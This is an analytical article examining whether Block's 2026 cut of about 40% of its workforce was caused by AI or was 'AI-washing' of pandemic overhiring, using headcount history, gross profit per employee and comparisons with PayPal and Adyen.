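# Were Block's 2026 layoffs caused by AI? The AI-washing accusations and the replies

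## What did Block announce, and what is it accused of?

Block, Inc. is an American financial technology company, founded in 2009 and formerly called Square. Its Square business now supplies shops and restaurants with card readers and related software. Block also owns Cash App, a phone app people use to send each other money, bank and borrow, and Afterpay, which lets shoppers pay in instalments. Jack Dorsey, who also co-founded Twitter, is Block's co-founder, chair and chief executive (his official title is "Block Head"). Amrita Ahuja is chief financial officer and chief operating officer.

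On 26 February 2026 Dorsey announced that Block would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000, and he gave AI as the reason. Other large employers had cut jobs in the preceding months, and some had played down any link to AI. Because Block instead cited AI openly, Stephen Innes of SPI Asset Management called it "a public case study" (quoted in Kurtenbach 2026, *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block*). Within hours, critics answered that AI was not the real reason, or not the main one. They accuse Block of what is usually called AI-washing: presenting layoffs as the result of AI when other causes explain them wholly or mostly.

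### The announcement

Dorsey announced the layoffs in a note to staff, which he also posted publicly from his @jack account. He wrote that over 4,000 people were "being asked to leave or entering into consultation". Consultation refers to the talks that some countries require before large-scale redundancies. He called the cut "nearly half", but Malik (2026), in *Block & Tackle*, puts the workforce at 10,205, so a fall to just under 6,000 is a cut of a little over 41%.

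Laid-off employees in the United States would get 20 weeks' salary plus a week for each year of service. Their equity would keep vesting until the end of May. They would also get six months of health care and $5,000 towards the transition, and could keep their work devices. Staff elsewhere would receive similar support, though the details varied by country.

Block expected the layoffs to result in charges of $450 million to $500 million, most of them in the first quarter, according to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the form US listed companies use to report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission. It expected to finish the cuts by the end of June. The charges work out at somewhat over $100,000 for each person leaving, including the cost of shares.

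Dorsey told staff in writing that the reason was that "intelligence tools", his term for AI, "paired with smaller and flatter teams" had changed what it means to build and run a company. He made the same case to investors that day in Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, adding that the company was "already seeing it internally". The 8-K describes the purpose more conventionally, in terms of organisational structure and strategy. On the earnings call, Ahuja said each engineer was shipping over 40% more production code than in September, according to the prepared remarks that Block published.

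Dorsey said he could either cut gradually over months or years "as this shift plays out" or act at once. He said he chose to act at once because repeated rounds of layoffs destroy morale, focus and trust. Block had already made cuts in 2024, in 2025 and earlier that same month. Ahuja gave a similar account to the magazine Fortune a week later. *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026) reports her view that a series of small, reactive cuts would have meant constantly rewiring how the company operates.

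This is a reasonable argument for making one cut rather than several if the company is going to end up at 6,000 people anyway, but it does not show that 6,000 is the right number. Ahuja said there was no top-down percentage target, and that leaders had instead worked out from the bottom up how many people they needed to keep the platforms reliable, meet compliance and risk obligations, and deliver the planned products. Dorsey told staff that the company had tested its choices "from multiple angles" and that some of them might still be wrong.

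He also wrote to shareholders that most companies were late to see what AI had changed, and predicted that within a year the majority would reach the same conclusion and "make similar structural changes". He told analysts on the call that he "wanted to get ahead of it", Banking Dive reported.

The year in Dorsey's forecast ends in late February 2027, and the evidence so far is mixed. The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts* (2026) cites figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas. In July 2026, AI was the reason companies gave most often for job cuts, for the fifth month in a row, and the firm had linked 112,000 job losses to AI so far that year. So companies are saying what Dorsey expected them to say. But his forecast was about the majority of companies, and the firm counts jobs. The Irish Times writes of dozens of large employers over three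 years, which is far from a majority. The figures also rely on the reasons companies give, which accusations of AI-washing call into question.

Even if the forecast comes true, that may not show that the reasoning behind it was right. In *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff* (Angelo, 2026), the economist Anton Korinek says that once a few companies start such a trend, competition may push others to follow. From outside, companies copying each other would look much the same as companies independently discovering that they need fewer people.

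### The results released the same day

Block announced the layoffs together with its results for 2025, and much of the later argument turns on two lines in those accounts.

Gross profit is revenue minus the direct costs of providing the service. Operating income is gross profit minus staff, marketing, administration and other running costs. Suppose a café takes a $100 card payment through Square. Square charges the café $3 and passes $1.80 of that on to banks and card networks, so its revenue is $3 and its gross profit is $1.20. If its running costs are $1, its operating income is 20 cents. If Square then lays off some engineers and its running costs fall to 80 cents, gross profit is still $1.20, but operating income doubles to 40 cents.

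These are the real figures, from the income statement in the shareholder letter:

| $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 21.92 | 24.12 | 24.19 |
| Direct costs | 14.41 | 15.23 | 13.83 |
| Gross profit | 7.50 | 8.89 | 10.36 |
| Running costs | 7.78 | 8.00 | 8.65 |
| Operating income | −0.28 | 0.89 | 1.71 |

Block prefers gross profit to revenue as a measure of its size, and its bitcoin business shows why. Bitcoin brought in $8.50 billion in 2025, about a third of revenue, but its direct costs were $8.08 billion, so it contributed only about 4% of gross profit. Total revenue barely changed that year, largely because bitcoin revenue fell, while gross profit rose 17%.

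Gross profit growth also sped up during the year, from 9% year over year in the first quarter to 14%, 18% and then 24% in the fourth, when gross profit reached $2.87 billion. Fourth-quarter net income fell to $116 million from $1.95 billion a year earlier, mostly because the 2024 figure included a one-off tax benefit of $1.9 billion and because the value of the bitcoin Block holds changed. The company also spent $2.3 billion during the year buying back its own shares, which suggests it was not short of money.

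A financial emergency cannot explain the layoffs. Block kept about 16 cents of each dollar of gross profit as operating income in 2025, and Dorsey said "we're not making this decision because we're in trouble." But good results don't favour his explanation over his critics'. A company can grow quickly and still employ more people than it needs, and growth makes it easier to keep the extra staff.

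Before the layoffs, Block had told investors to expect gross profit to grow 17% in 2026. On 26 February it raised that forecast to 18%, or $12.20 billion. It also expected adjusted operating income, which leaves out certain items, including restructuring charges such as severance, to grow 54% to $3.20 billion. Ahuja said that this reflected a smaller cost base as well as growth. Subtracting adjusted operating income from gross profit leaves running costs of about $9.0 billion for 2026, against about $8.3 billion for 2025 on the same basis. Block therefore expected these costs to grow by about 9%, half the rate of gross profit. They would rise even with 4,000 fewer people because it planned to spend more on sales and marketing and expected larger losses on loans. Dorsey told shareholders that a smaller team could do more, but the forecast for gross profit growth had risen by only one percentage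 point. Investors liked the new outlook, and the shares jumped.

### Three charges that share a name

AI-washing broadly means overstating how much a company uses AI, as Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?* explains. The term was already being used more narrowly, about layoffs, before Block's announcement. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used it that way at a summit in India earlier in February, when he distinguished between companies blaming AI for layoffs "that they would otherwise do" and "real displacement by AI", as Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune.

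Altman's test, whether the layoffs would have happened anyway, is a good one. But people who accuse Block of AI-washing don't all mean the same thing by it, and evidence that would refute one version of the accusation may not refute another.

Some critics say AI played no part in the layoffs. VentureBeat's *Jack Dorsey's Block cuts 40% of staff, 4,000 people* quotes the entrepreneur Marcelo P. Lima, who wrote on X that everyone would assume Dorsey was acting because of AI, and added, "He's not." To prove this, a critic would have to show that something else would have led to about the same cut at about the same time. A layoff plan that predated the AI tools would be enough. Evidence that Block had too many employees is relevant but not enough, because companies can carry surplus staff for years, and it doesn't explain why Block made the cut in February 2026. The claim is false if Block cut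 even one sizeable team because AI tools had taken over its work.

A more common charge is that AI played a part in the layoffs but Dorsey exaggerated it. Will Slaughter, another critic on X, wrote that the layoffs had "much more to do with" poor management than with AI. Zachary Gunn, an analyst at the investment bank Financial Technology Partners, was quoted in Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026), which The Star reprinted. He thought the cuts were "more about the business being bloated for so long" than about AI. The Decoder's *Block cuts nearly half its workforce as Dorsey credits AI* accused Dorsey of "at least partially" AI-washing. Testing these claims requires an estimate of how many of the 4,000 jobs would have gone without AI. The most useful evidence would be a breakdown of the lost jobs by team, with an account of who or what does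 each team's work now. An example of a tool that saves engineers time, or of a team that was too big, is not enough to settle the question.

The remaining charge is that Block cut jobs because it expects AI to do the work, although AI does not do it yet. Such cuts are called anticipatory layoffs. Dorsey's statements refer to both the present ("We're already seeing it internally") and the future (cutting now instead of "as this shift plays out"). Ahuja was more specific on the earnings call, saying that some of Block's automation projects were nearly fully rolled out and others were "earlier in their maturity". Testing this charge means comparing what the tools could do in February with the work the departing employees did, then checking whether the remaining staff kept up and whether Block had to hire people back.

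An anticipatory layoff may not be AI-washing. A chief executive who cuts jobs because he sincerely expects AI to take over the work has cut them because of AI. He may be wrong about the technology, and 4,000 people may lose their jobs because of his mistake, but he has given his real reason. The layoff becomes AI-washing if he says AI has already taken over the work when he only expects it to, or if he uses that expectation to cover cuts he wanted for other reasons.

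In a January report quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Layoff News Sparks ‘AI Washing’ Worries*, the research firm Forrester conflated premature layoffs with financially motivated ones. It observed that many companies announcing AI-related layoffs have no mature AI applications ready to fill the roles, and described the trend as attributing "financially motivated cuts" to AI. The lack of applications is evidence that the layoffs are premature, but it is weaker evidence of a financial motive, since an over-optimistic executive would also cut jobs before the tools were ready.

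Motive is the hardest part for an outsider to check. One interviewee told Quartz that executives can cite AI as a reason for layoffs that is "difficult to disprove", because AI's real effects are so complicated. An explanation that is hard to disprove is usually also hard to confirm, which is a problem for Block's defenders too.

### The dispute from 26 February to 8 March

- 26 February: Dorsey, in his note to staff and the shareholder letter; Dorsey and Ahuja, on the earnings call; Slaughter and Lima, on X.
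- 27 February: Dorsey, replying to Slaughter on X.
- 28 February: Om Malik, a writer and investor in San Francisco, on his website.
- 1 March: Gunn and Ahuja, in the Bloomberg article.
- 4 March: Aaron Zamost, head of communications, policy and people at Square from 2015 to 2020, in a New York Times essay, *I Worked for Block. Its A.I. Job Cuts Aren’t What They Seem* (2026).
- 6 March: Ahuja, in her interview with Estrada for Fortune.
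- By 8 March: current and former Block workers, speaking anonymously to The Guardian, as HRD's *Inside Block's major lay-off* reported.

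## Did Block hire too many people, and had it already corrected this?

Most of the critics who answered Dorsey argued that Block had hired far more people than it needed during the pandemic and was now laying them off. Dorsey conceded the overhiring but said Block had corrected the mistake behind it in mid-2024, about a year and a half before the layoffs.

### How fast Block grew

| End of year | Full-time employees | Change over the year |
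|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3,835 | |
| 2021 | about 8,500 | |
| 2022 | 12,428 | +46% |
| 2023 | 12,985 | +4% |
| 2024 | 11,372 | −12% |
| 2025 | 10,205 | −10% |

Malik cites the figures for 2019 and 2022. The 2021 figure follows from the 46% headcount growth Block gave analysts for 2022. Block (2024) reported the peak of 12,985 in its annual report for 2023. The company reported 11,372 a year later, and its *Form 10-K* for 2025 has the latest figure. Malik writes that the company "nearly quadrupled in three years", but by his own numbers it slightly more than tripled.

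He also attributes "a big chunk" of the growth to the purchase of Afterpay, which closed in January 2022. This seems to overstate Afterpay's share. Afterpay had more than 1,300 employees when the companies announced the deal in August 2021 (Wagner, 2021). That is about a third of the people Block added in 2022, but only 15% of those it added between 2019 and 2022. Even if Afterpay had doubled its staff before the deal closed, Block would have hired about 70% of the people added over that longer period itself.

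Fast hiring is overhiring only if the business doesn't grow to match. Block reported gross profit of $4.42 billion for 2021 and average growth of 53% a year since 2019, which puts the 2019 figure at about $1.9 billion. It reported $5.99 billion for 2022, so gross profit also slightly more than tripled between 2019 and 2022. Gross profit grew a little faster than the workforce until the end of 2021. In 2022 the workforce grew 46% while gross profit grew 36%, and some of that increase in gross profit came with Afterpay.

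On this measure, the worst overhiring came in 2022, later than the phrase "COVID overhiring" suggests. But the measure may understate overhiring in the earlier years. Government payments to households had raised Cash App's gross profit, and Block warned investors that growth linked to stimulus programmes might not last. A company that hires to match a temporary boom can end up with too many people even if its ratios look healthy at the time.

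Dorsey himself had decided by late 2023 that the company was too big. He told staff that its growth "has far outpaced the growth of our business and revenue", Fortune (2024) reported.

### The critics' case

In the X post that framed the argument, Slaughter said Block had grown from about 3,900 people in December 2019 to about 12,500 in December 2022. He wrote that the company was "unwinding less than half an insane COVID overhiring binge" and blamed Dorsey's "managerial incompetence". Zee Business' *Amid AI-linked Block layoffs, Jack Dorsey on why headcount grew explosively* quotes the post without naming him.

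Gunn, the analyst who called the business "bloated for so long", also based his view on the total number of employees. According to the Bloomberg article that quotes him, reprinted by The Star, Block was slower than its peers to scale back. Its headcount was still growing in 2023, which fits this account. Bloomberg also reported that Dorsey had a reputation for weak financial discipline and that Elon Musk cut 80% of the staff at Twitter, Dorsey's other company, soon after buying it.

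Tangermann's *Jack Dorsey Isn’t Telling the Real Story About Block’s AI Layoffs* quotes two more critics. Dan Dolev, an analyst at the investment bank Mizuho, told the Wall Street Journal that "the vast majority of these cuts were probably not due to AI". Jason Karsh, a former Block employee, called the layoffs "organizational bloat wearing an AI costume". Neither quotation comes with an estimate of how many jobs were surplus, which Dolev would need to support his claim about a "vast majority".

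Malik made the most detailed case. He accuses Dorsey of "narrative substitution", which here means telling people that AI has transformed Block so that they won't blame the layoffs on his poor management. Besides the headcount, he points to Block's purchase of the music streaming service Tidal and to a company party in September 2025 that cost $68.1 million. He also calculates that Block keeps less of its gross profit as operating income than its rivals PayPal and Adyen do.

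The party is weak evidence that Block hired too many people. It cost about 0.8% of Block's running costs for 2025. Along with the purchase of Tidal, it suggests that Block was careless with money and may well have been careless about hiring too, but that is far from showing that 4,000 jobs were unnecessary.

Malik also assumes that overhiring and AI can't both explain the layoffs. Block could have hired too many people in 2022 and then found in 2025 that AI tools let it manage with fewer. To show that Dorsey cited AI in place of overhiring, a critic would have to show that Block still had excess staff from that hiring in February 2026, and that the excess was large enough to account for most of the cut.

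### The cap and the earlier cuts

The Decoder argued that the cuts were "already in the works" because Block had capped its headcount at 12,000 in November 2023.

In February 2023 Block still expected to increase its headcount by 10% that year. By the end of September it had about 13,000 employees, according to Payments Dive. Dorsey then announced the cap in a letter to shareholders, attached to Block's *Current Report on Form 8-K* (2023). He said the cap would stay until the business had "meaningfully outpaced the growth of the company", and admitted that the opposite was true at the time. Block had also capped its headcount a year before it went public in 2015, and Dorsey thought that had worked well.

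The letter also attributed some of the excess to "structural duplication and redundancy" that Block had created while building its four business units. Dorsey wanted to move more of this work back to the centre. Ahuja told analysts that Block would also use performance management to reach the cap, and that she expected a smaller team by the end of 2024.

Block got under the cap much sooner. In January 2024 it moved to cut about 1,000 jobs. In Capital Brief's *Layoffs at ‘very, very dysfunctional’ Block spark fears for Afterpay's future*, former Afterpay staff described a clumsy integration and culture clashes. On 22 February Dorsey told shareholders, in a letter attached to Block's *Current Report on Form 8-K* (2024), that the company was under the cap.

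The cap is good evidence that Dorsey thought Block was overstaffed before AI tools could do much of its work, but poor evidence that he was already planning the 2026 layoffs. In the February 2024 letter he wrote that Block would keep the cap until it held the company back, "which is likely years out", so he expected Block to need more than 12,000 people one day. By the end of 2025 Block was about 1,800 people below the cap, so it didn't need to cut anyone to comply. Dorsey must have changed his mind about how many people the company needed at some point in those two years, and the cap doesn't explain why.

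The Decoder is also wrong to say that the cap came before "any AI push". In the letter announcing it, Dorsey complained that Block had not been using its AI talent effectively and promised to put "a huge premium" on this work, starting with the productivity of its engineers. But the reasons he gave for the cap were duplication, costs and a lack of priorities, not AI.

Block next corrected its structure. Until 2024, Square, Cash App, Tidal and Block's other units each had its own engineers, designers, product managers and salespeople. Dorsey reorganised Square by type of work early that year. *Jack Dorsey is about to overhaul Block in a reorg* (Hays, 2024) reported that in July Dorsey told staff he would do the same to the whole of Block and "disband our business unit reporting structure". All engineers would belong to one organisation, all designers to another, and so on. Dorsey was referring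 to this change when he later said that Block had corrected its mistake.

Block then made more cuts, at Tidal in late 2024 and across the company in March 2025. It had 1,167 fewer employees at the end of 2025 than a year earlier. Its annual report for 2024 still included the cap, but the report for 2025 replaced it with the plan to cut more than 40% of the workforce.

Then, in early February 2026, Block began telling hundreds of employees during their annual performance reviews that they might lose their jobs. On 7 February, Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) reported in *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* that up to 10% of the workforce, or about 1,000 people, were at risk. When Dorsey announced the much larger cut on 26 February, he still described Block as having over 10,000 people, so either most of those at risk had kept their jobs or he was still counting them.

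Dorsey told an all-hands meeting that month that "a sizable portion of our population have been phoning it in", according to Malik, who comments that this "is not an AI story". Malik has a point, because if many people were doing little work, Block could lose them without losing much output, whatever its AI tools could do. But a job may still be needed even if the person in it does it badly. Companies often replace people they dismiss for poor performance, and we can't tell from Dorsey's remark how many of these jobs Block would have filled again.

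### Dorsey's reply

Dorsey answered Slaughter on X on 27 February. "Yes we over-hired during COVID," he wrote. He said this was because he had set up Square and Cash App as two separate company structures "rather than 1", as quoted by ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle. He went on to say that Block had fixed this in the middle of 2024, and that Slaughter's criticism overlooked how much more complex the company had become. He wrote that the complexity came from lending, banking and "BNPL" (buy now, pay later), the instalment credit that Afterpay offers. He added that Block was aiming for gross profit of more than $2 million per employee, about four times its level before the pandemic.

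Malik says that the AI explanation "fell apart" with this post, which he describes as a confession. But he ends his quotation at "rather than 1", just before Dorsey says that Block had corrected the mistake. Dorsey had already told shareholders about the duplication more than two years earlier, in the letter announcing the cap. The post's new material was a defence in two parts.

Block corrected its duplicated structure in mid-2024, but it is doubtful that it also corrected its number of staff. Suppose Square and Cash App each had 20 people working on fraud checks, and 25 could do the work for both. Putting all 40 under one manager makes the duplication easier to see, but Block still employs 15 people too many until it cuts those jobs or moves the people to other work. A person familiar with the July 2024 reorganisation told Hays that Dorsey had not mentioned further layoffs.

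Outside estimates suggest that Block lost few jobs in the months that followed. *How many employees does Block have?*, by the workforce-tracking company Revelio Labs, shows headcount falling by about 1,000 in the first half of 2024 and then staying almost flat, at 10,899 in the second quarter and 10,927 in the fourth. These estimates are rough. They are about 1,000 below Block's own count for the end of 2023 and show less than half of the fall Block reported for 2025, so they could also have missed a modest reduction in late 2024. Still, if merging the two structures had quickly removed many duplicate jobs, the estimates should show some sign of it.

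Block shrank by 10% in 2025, and the merger may have made that possible. By the end of that year it had 21% fewer employees than at its peak in 2023, while gross profit had grown 38%. The business had therefore far outgrown the company, which was Dorsey's condition for lifting the cap. He could fairly say that Block had corrected much of its overhiring, but it may not have corrected all of it, since he was complaining that same month about how many of his staff were coasting.

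The point about complexity is a reasonable answer to anyone who treats the 2019 headcount as the right one. Cash App made $3.6 billion of short-term loans in 2023, and Block now owns Afterpay and a bank regulated in Utah. Lending requires people to judge credit risk, deal with customers who don't repay and satisfy regulators. A company that mainly processed card payments and transfers would need fewer people for this work.

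But Block did not give up lending, banking or instalment credit in February 2026. If those businesses justified employing 10,000 people in 2025, Dorsey has to explain why 6,000 are enough to run them now. His explanation is AI. The more of its overhiring Block had already corrected, the more work the AI tools must have taken over for his explanation to hold. If Block had corrected all of it, AI and the flatter organisation have to account for the whole cut of about 4,200 people.

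### How much was left to correct

Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2023, Block grew by 9,150 people. This is how much of that growth it has reversed, taking the new headcount as 6,000:

| | People | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Gone by the end of 2025 | 2,780 | 30% |
| February 2026 cut | about 4,200 | 46% |
| Still at Block afterwards | about 2,170 | 24% |

Slaughter was right that the February cut undid less than half of the growth, but together with the earlier reductions it undid about three quarters. The earlier reductions had undone less than a third, so Block could still have had many surplus staff before the February 2026 cut. The critics' explanation is therefore at least arithmetically possible.

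But some of the growth in the table was necessary. Even at 6,000 people, Block would be 56% larger than in 2019, with about five and a half times the gross profit. It almost certainly could not run today's business with 3,835 people and 2019's tools. To know how much of the February cut corrected overhiring, we would need to know how many people Block would have needed in 2026 without AI. If it would have needed 6,000, the critics are right about the whole cut. If it would have needed 9,000, overhiring accounts for about 1,200 of the 4,200 jobs.

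Neither Dorsey nor any of the critics quoted here gives such a number. The cap gives some idea of what Dorsey thought in 2023, when he wanted to reduce the workforce from about 13,000 to 12,000. By that standard, Block had removed its surplus by February 2024, and by the end of 2025 it had cut nearly three times that surplus. But Dorsey may have chosen a target he knew the company could reach, and because he had built the organisation himself, he was not in the best position to judge how overstaffed it was.

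Block's workforce was already shrinking, which suggests that a substantial minority of the jobs it cut in 2026 would have gone that year anyway. It lost 1,613 people in 2024 and 1,167 in 2025, or about 1,400 a year on average, and the performance reviews in early February put about 1,000 jobs at risk. Losing 1,000 to 1,400 people in 2026 would have meant roughly a quarter to a third as many job losses as Block's layoffs. This is a crude estimate, since AI may already have contributed to the fall in 2025, and Block might have replaced some of the people it dismissed. At the average pace of the previous two years, Block would not have reached 6,000 employees until about the end of 2028.

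That leaves roughly 3,000 jobs to explain. AI could be the reason, but so could a decision to eliminate all at once a surplus that Block would otherwise have carried for years. Block had also promised investors in November 2023 that it would meet the "Rule of 40" in 2026. In Block's version, gross profit growth plus adjusted operating income as a percentage of gross profit must total at least 40. The total was 29 in 2023 and about 37 in 2025, and the forecast Block issued with the layoffs implies about 44. So Block had a reason to hold down costs before Dorsey made his case for AI. But the forecast exceeds the target by about four points, so the promise doesn't explain why the cut had to be so large.

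Ahuja said leaders worked out the new headcount from the bottom up, and Dorsey has since added details on a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia, quoted by Fortune (2026). He said they asked at each step for the minimum number of people, and that one aim was to "rebuild the company as an intelligence". They imagined a company built from scratch with the latest AI tools, and arrived at a cut of about 40%.

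An exercise like this finds every job the company can do without, whatever the reason. For example, a team of ten might always have been able to manage with eight, and with six once it had good AI tools. If the leaders ask for the minimum, the answer is six, and they lay off four people. They may honestly believe that AI made all four layoffs possible, because they had AI in mind when they asked, but two of the four were surplus before the tools arrived. To tell the two groups apart, Block's leaders would have had to also ask how many people they would need without the tools.

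## Do Block's figures per employee refute the charge of bloat?

Ahuja argues that Block's results show the layoffs were not a correction of overhiring. "I don't think this is about bloat," she told Estrada in the Fortune interview, citing Block's annual gross profit per employee. By her account, it was about $500,000 in 2019 and stayed there while Block grew to around 13,000 people. It then rose to roughly $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and it will reach about $2 million in 2026 if Block meets its targets.

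Dorsey had already used the same measure in his reply to Slaughter on X. VentureBeat quotes him as saying the figure "stayed flat at ~$500k from 2019 until 2024" and that Block runs efficiently, "better than most". He also told Wired that Block was level with or ahead of its peers on gross profit per employee.

The reasoning seems to be that a bloated company employs people who add little, so its gross profit per employee should be low or falling. Block's figure held steady through the hiring years, then doubled as the company adopted AI tools.

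### Are the numbers right?

This is the same series worked out from Block's reported gross profit and its headcount at the end of each year:

| Year | Gross profit ($ billion) | Gross profit per employee | Ahuja's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 1.9 | about $490,000 | $500,000 |
| 2021 | 4.42 | about $520,000 | roughly unchanged |
| 2022 | 5.99 | $482,000 | roughly unchanged |
| 2023 | 7.50 | $578,000 | roughly unchanged |
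| 2024 | 8.89 | $782,000 | $750,000 |
| 2025 | 10.36 | $1,015,000 | $1 million |
| 2026 (target) | 12.20 | about $2,030,000 | $2 million |

Ahuja's figures are close to correct, but gross profit per employee began rising in 2023. Gross profit grew 25% that year, as she told analysts in Block's *4Q23 Prepared Remarks from Earnings Call*, while headcount grew only 4%. The ratio therefore rose about 20% before the workforce started to shrink.

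It also rose well before Block had its main AI tool, goose, an agent the company built that uses language models to write code and automate other tasks. In March 2026 Ahuja said Block had been using goose internally for about 18 months, which means since roughly September 2024. More than half of the rise between 2022 and 2025 had happened by the end of 2024, when goose had been in use for about four months. Block's staff may have used other AI tools before goose, but Ahuja gives no evidence that those had a large effect.

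The flat gross profit per employee between 2019 and 2022 is not much of a defence either, because prices rose over that period and the figure therefore fell in real terms. A payments company should also need fewer people per dollar of gross profit as it grows, since it can serve new customers with the app it has already built. Block's gross profit tripled in those three years without any such gain. Dorsey's admission that he had built two company structures would explain this well, since a company that duplicates its teams as it expands loses the benefit of its size. So would the complexity of lending and banking, which he also cited. Whatever the explanation, the flat ratio shows only that Block hired in step with its gross profit, not whether it needed all the people it hired.

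### How a layoff doubles the figure

The 2026 target is the most striking number in Ahuja's series, but most of the increase from 2025 comes from the layoffs. In 2025 Block made $10.36 billion with 10,205 people, or about $1.02 million each. For 2026 it forecast $12.20 billion, or about $2.03 million each with about 6,000 people.

That doubling comes from two changes. Gross profit would be 1.18 times as large under the forecast, and dividing it among 6,000 people instead of 10,205 would multiply the figure per employee by another 1.70. The forecast growth alone would have raised gross profit per employee to about $1.20 million, while the layoffs alone would have raised it to $1.73 million.

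Block's gross profit per employee would be the same if it had chosen the 4,200 people to lay off at random, provided it still made $12.20 billion in gross profit. Block expected its gross profit to grow even with 41% fewer staff. Ahuja takes this as a sign of how much the AI tools can do, but Slaughter or Gunn could take it as a sign of how little Block needed the people who left. When a company cuts surplus staff, its gross profit per employee should rise sharply while its gross profit continues as before, so Block's target is what one would expect if the critics were right.

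Even if Block meets the forecast, the result will be hard to interpret, because much of a payments company's gross profit in any year comes from customers it signed up and products it built in earlier years. A restaurant that started using Square in 2023 still pays fees on each card transaction in 2026, regardless of who has left Block since. If Block cut too many engineers, the damage might take a year or more to appear in gross profit.

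The $2 million figure also divides a full year's gross profit by the headcount left after the cuts, although more than 10,000 people worked at Block for the first two months of the year. Dividing by the average of each year's opening and closing headcounts gives about $960,000 per employee for 2025 and $1.5 million for 2026. The 2026 figure is probably too low, since Block planned to finish the cuts by the end of June rather than spread them over the year. But gross profit per person working at Block in 2026 would still be less than $2 million.

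Malik, arguing the opposite side, makes a related mistake. He writes that the 2026 forecast implies each remaining employee "will produce 2.6 times what they did in 2025", and finds this hard to believe. He doesn't show his working, but adjusted operating income per employee would rise by that factor, from about $204,000 to $533,000. As with Ahuja's figure, a factor of 1.70 comes from the smaller headcount. To hit the target, Block has to keep its customers, grow by 18% and spend less on staff, none of which requires anyone to work 2.6 times as fast.

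### Why the figure rose before the layoffs

The rise in gross profit per employee in 2024 and 2025 is better evidence for Ahuja, because it happened before Block announced the cuts. The figure went from $578,000 to $1,015,000 in two years, a factor of 1.76. Gross profit grew by a factor of 1.38, and the shrinking workforce raised the figure by a further factor of 1.27.

Block has explained the shrinking workforce without mentioning AI. AI was not among Dorsey's reasons for the headcount cap in 2023. Block later reported that it had spent $21.7 million less on product development staff in 2025 because headcount had fallen, and attributed the fall to its "cost efficiency goals and employee headcount cap". It had also given up some work in 2024, when, as Fortune reported, it closed Cash App's operations in the UK and cancelled a planned international expansion. AI may have made it easier to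 manage with fewer people, but Block gave these reasons before it had layoffs to defend or, in the 2025 report, in a passage about routine costs.

That leaves the growth in gross profit, most of which came from lending. Block puts its loans, apart from instalment credit, in a category called Financial Solutions, along with services such as instant transfers and savings. The category's gross profit (revenue minus direct costs) grew by about $900 million in 2025, 61% of the company's total growth in gross profit. Revenue from Borrow, Cash App's short-term loans, rose by $687 million. The direct costs of the whole category rose by only $29 million, so nearly all of the extra Borrow revenue became gross profit.

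Direct costs were so low partly because Block does not count bad loans among them. If Cash App lends someone $100 for a $5 fee, the fee goes into gross profit, but if the borrower never repays, the lost $100 goes into running costs, which are subtracted later. Block's losses on loans, instalment credit and disputed payments rose by $543 million in 2025, to $1.34 billion. Subtracting these losses leaves gross profit per employee of about $712,000 in 2024 and $884,000 in 2025, a rise of 24% instead of 30%. This may subtract slightly too much for 2025, because during that year Block began keeping Borrow loans on its own books and recording expected losses as soon as it made the loans.

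Lending requires money as well as people. According to the shareholder letter, Block put $3.0 billion of capital into expanding its loans during 2025. Gross profit per employee includes the return on that money, so it can rise when Block lends more, even if its employees are no more productive.

Setting aside lending and the smaller workforce, we roughly estimate that growth in the rest of the business accounts for only about $50,000 of the $233,000 rise in gross profit per employee in 2025. If Financial Solutions had made no more gross profit than in 2024, and Block had kept all 11,372 of its employees, gross profit per employee would have been about $832,000 in 2025, compared with $782,000 the year before.

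AI could have contributed more than this, because it could also have helped the lending business. Ahuja's best example comes from that business. She told Estrada that Block had built a credit-risk model in a fraction of the quarter such work used to take. Building such models faster could let Block lend safely to more people. But she did not say how much extra lending resulted, and in its annual report Block attributed Borrow's growth to expanding access to the product, without saying that AI made this possible.

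The pattern of growth during 2025 is awkward for an explanation based on AI coding tools, which should help engineers throughout the company. Here is the growth in gross profit compared with the same quarter a year earlier, from the shareholder letter:

| 2025 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Solutions | 16% | 20% | 34% | 51% |
| Commerce Enablement (payments, cards, instalment credit) | 9% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
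| Square, across categories | 9% | 11% | 9% | 7% |

Growth sped up sharply in Financial Solutions, was steady in payments and slowed at Square. The rise in code shipped per engineer that Ahuja cited on the earnings call began only in September, too late to explain most of the year's results. New code also takes time to earn money, so any benefit might only show up in 2026 or later, in which case the 2025 figures can't be evidence of it.

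Estrada (2026) discusses Ahuja's series in a later Fortune article, *Why Block's COO is tracking ‘gross profit per employee’*. She writes that the measure began climbing as AI tools "embedded more deeply" at Block, but that market conditions, product expansion and cost management also play a role. Block's accounts suggest that product expansion and cost management played the larger role.

### Block against PayPal and Adyen

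Dorsey's comparison with peers is a better test of bloat than Block's own history, because it depends on how many people similar companies need. Malik compares Block with PayPal and with Adyen, a Dutch company that processes payments for merchants, and Block has the lowest operating income per employee. He doesn't report gross profit per employee for any of the three, but it can be worked out from his figures. For example, he puts PayPal's operating income at $269,000 per employee and 41% of gross profit, so its gross profit is about $656,000 per employee.

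| 2025 | Gross profit per employee | Share kept as operating income | Operating income per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | $1,015,000 | 16% | $167,000 |
| PayPal | about $656,000 | 41% | $269,000 |
| Adyen | about $530,000 | 53% | $281,000 |

Block's row matches its annual report. If Malik's figures for the other two companies are correct, Dorsey was right about 2025. Block's gross profit per employee was well above both rivals', and would still be higher, at $884,000, after subtracting its losses on loans and payments. But the lead was recent. In 2022 Block's gross profit per employee was $482,000, less than either rival's in 2025, so the comparison doesn't support Dorsey's suggestion that Block had been efficient all along.

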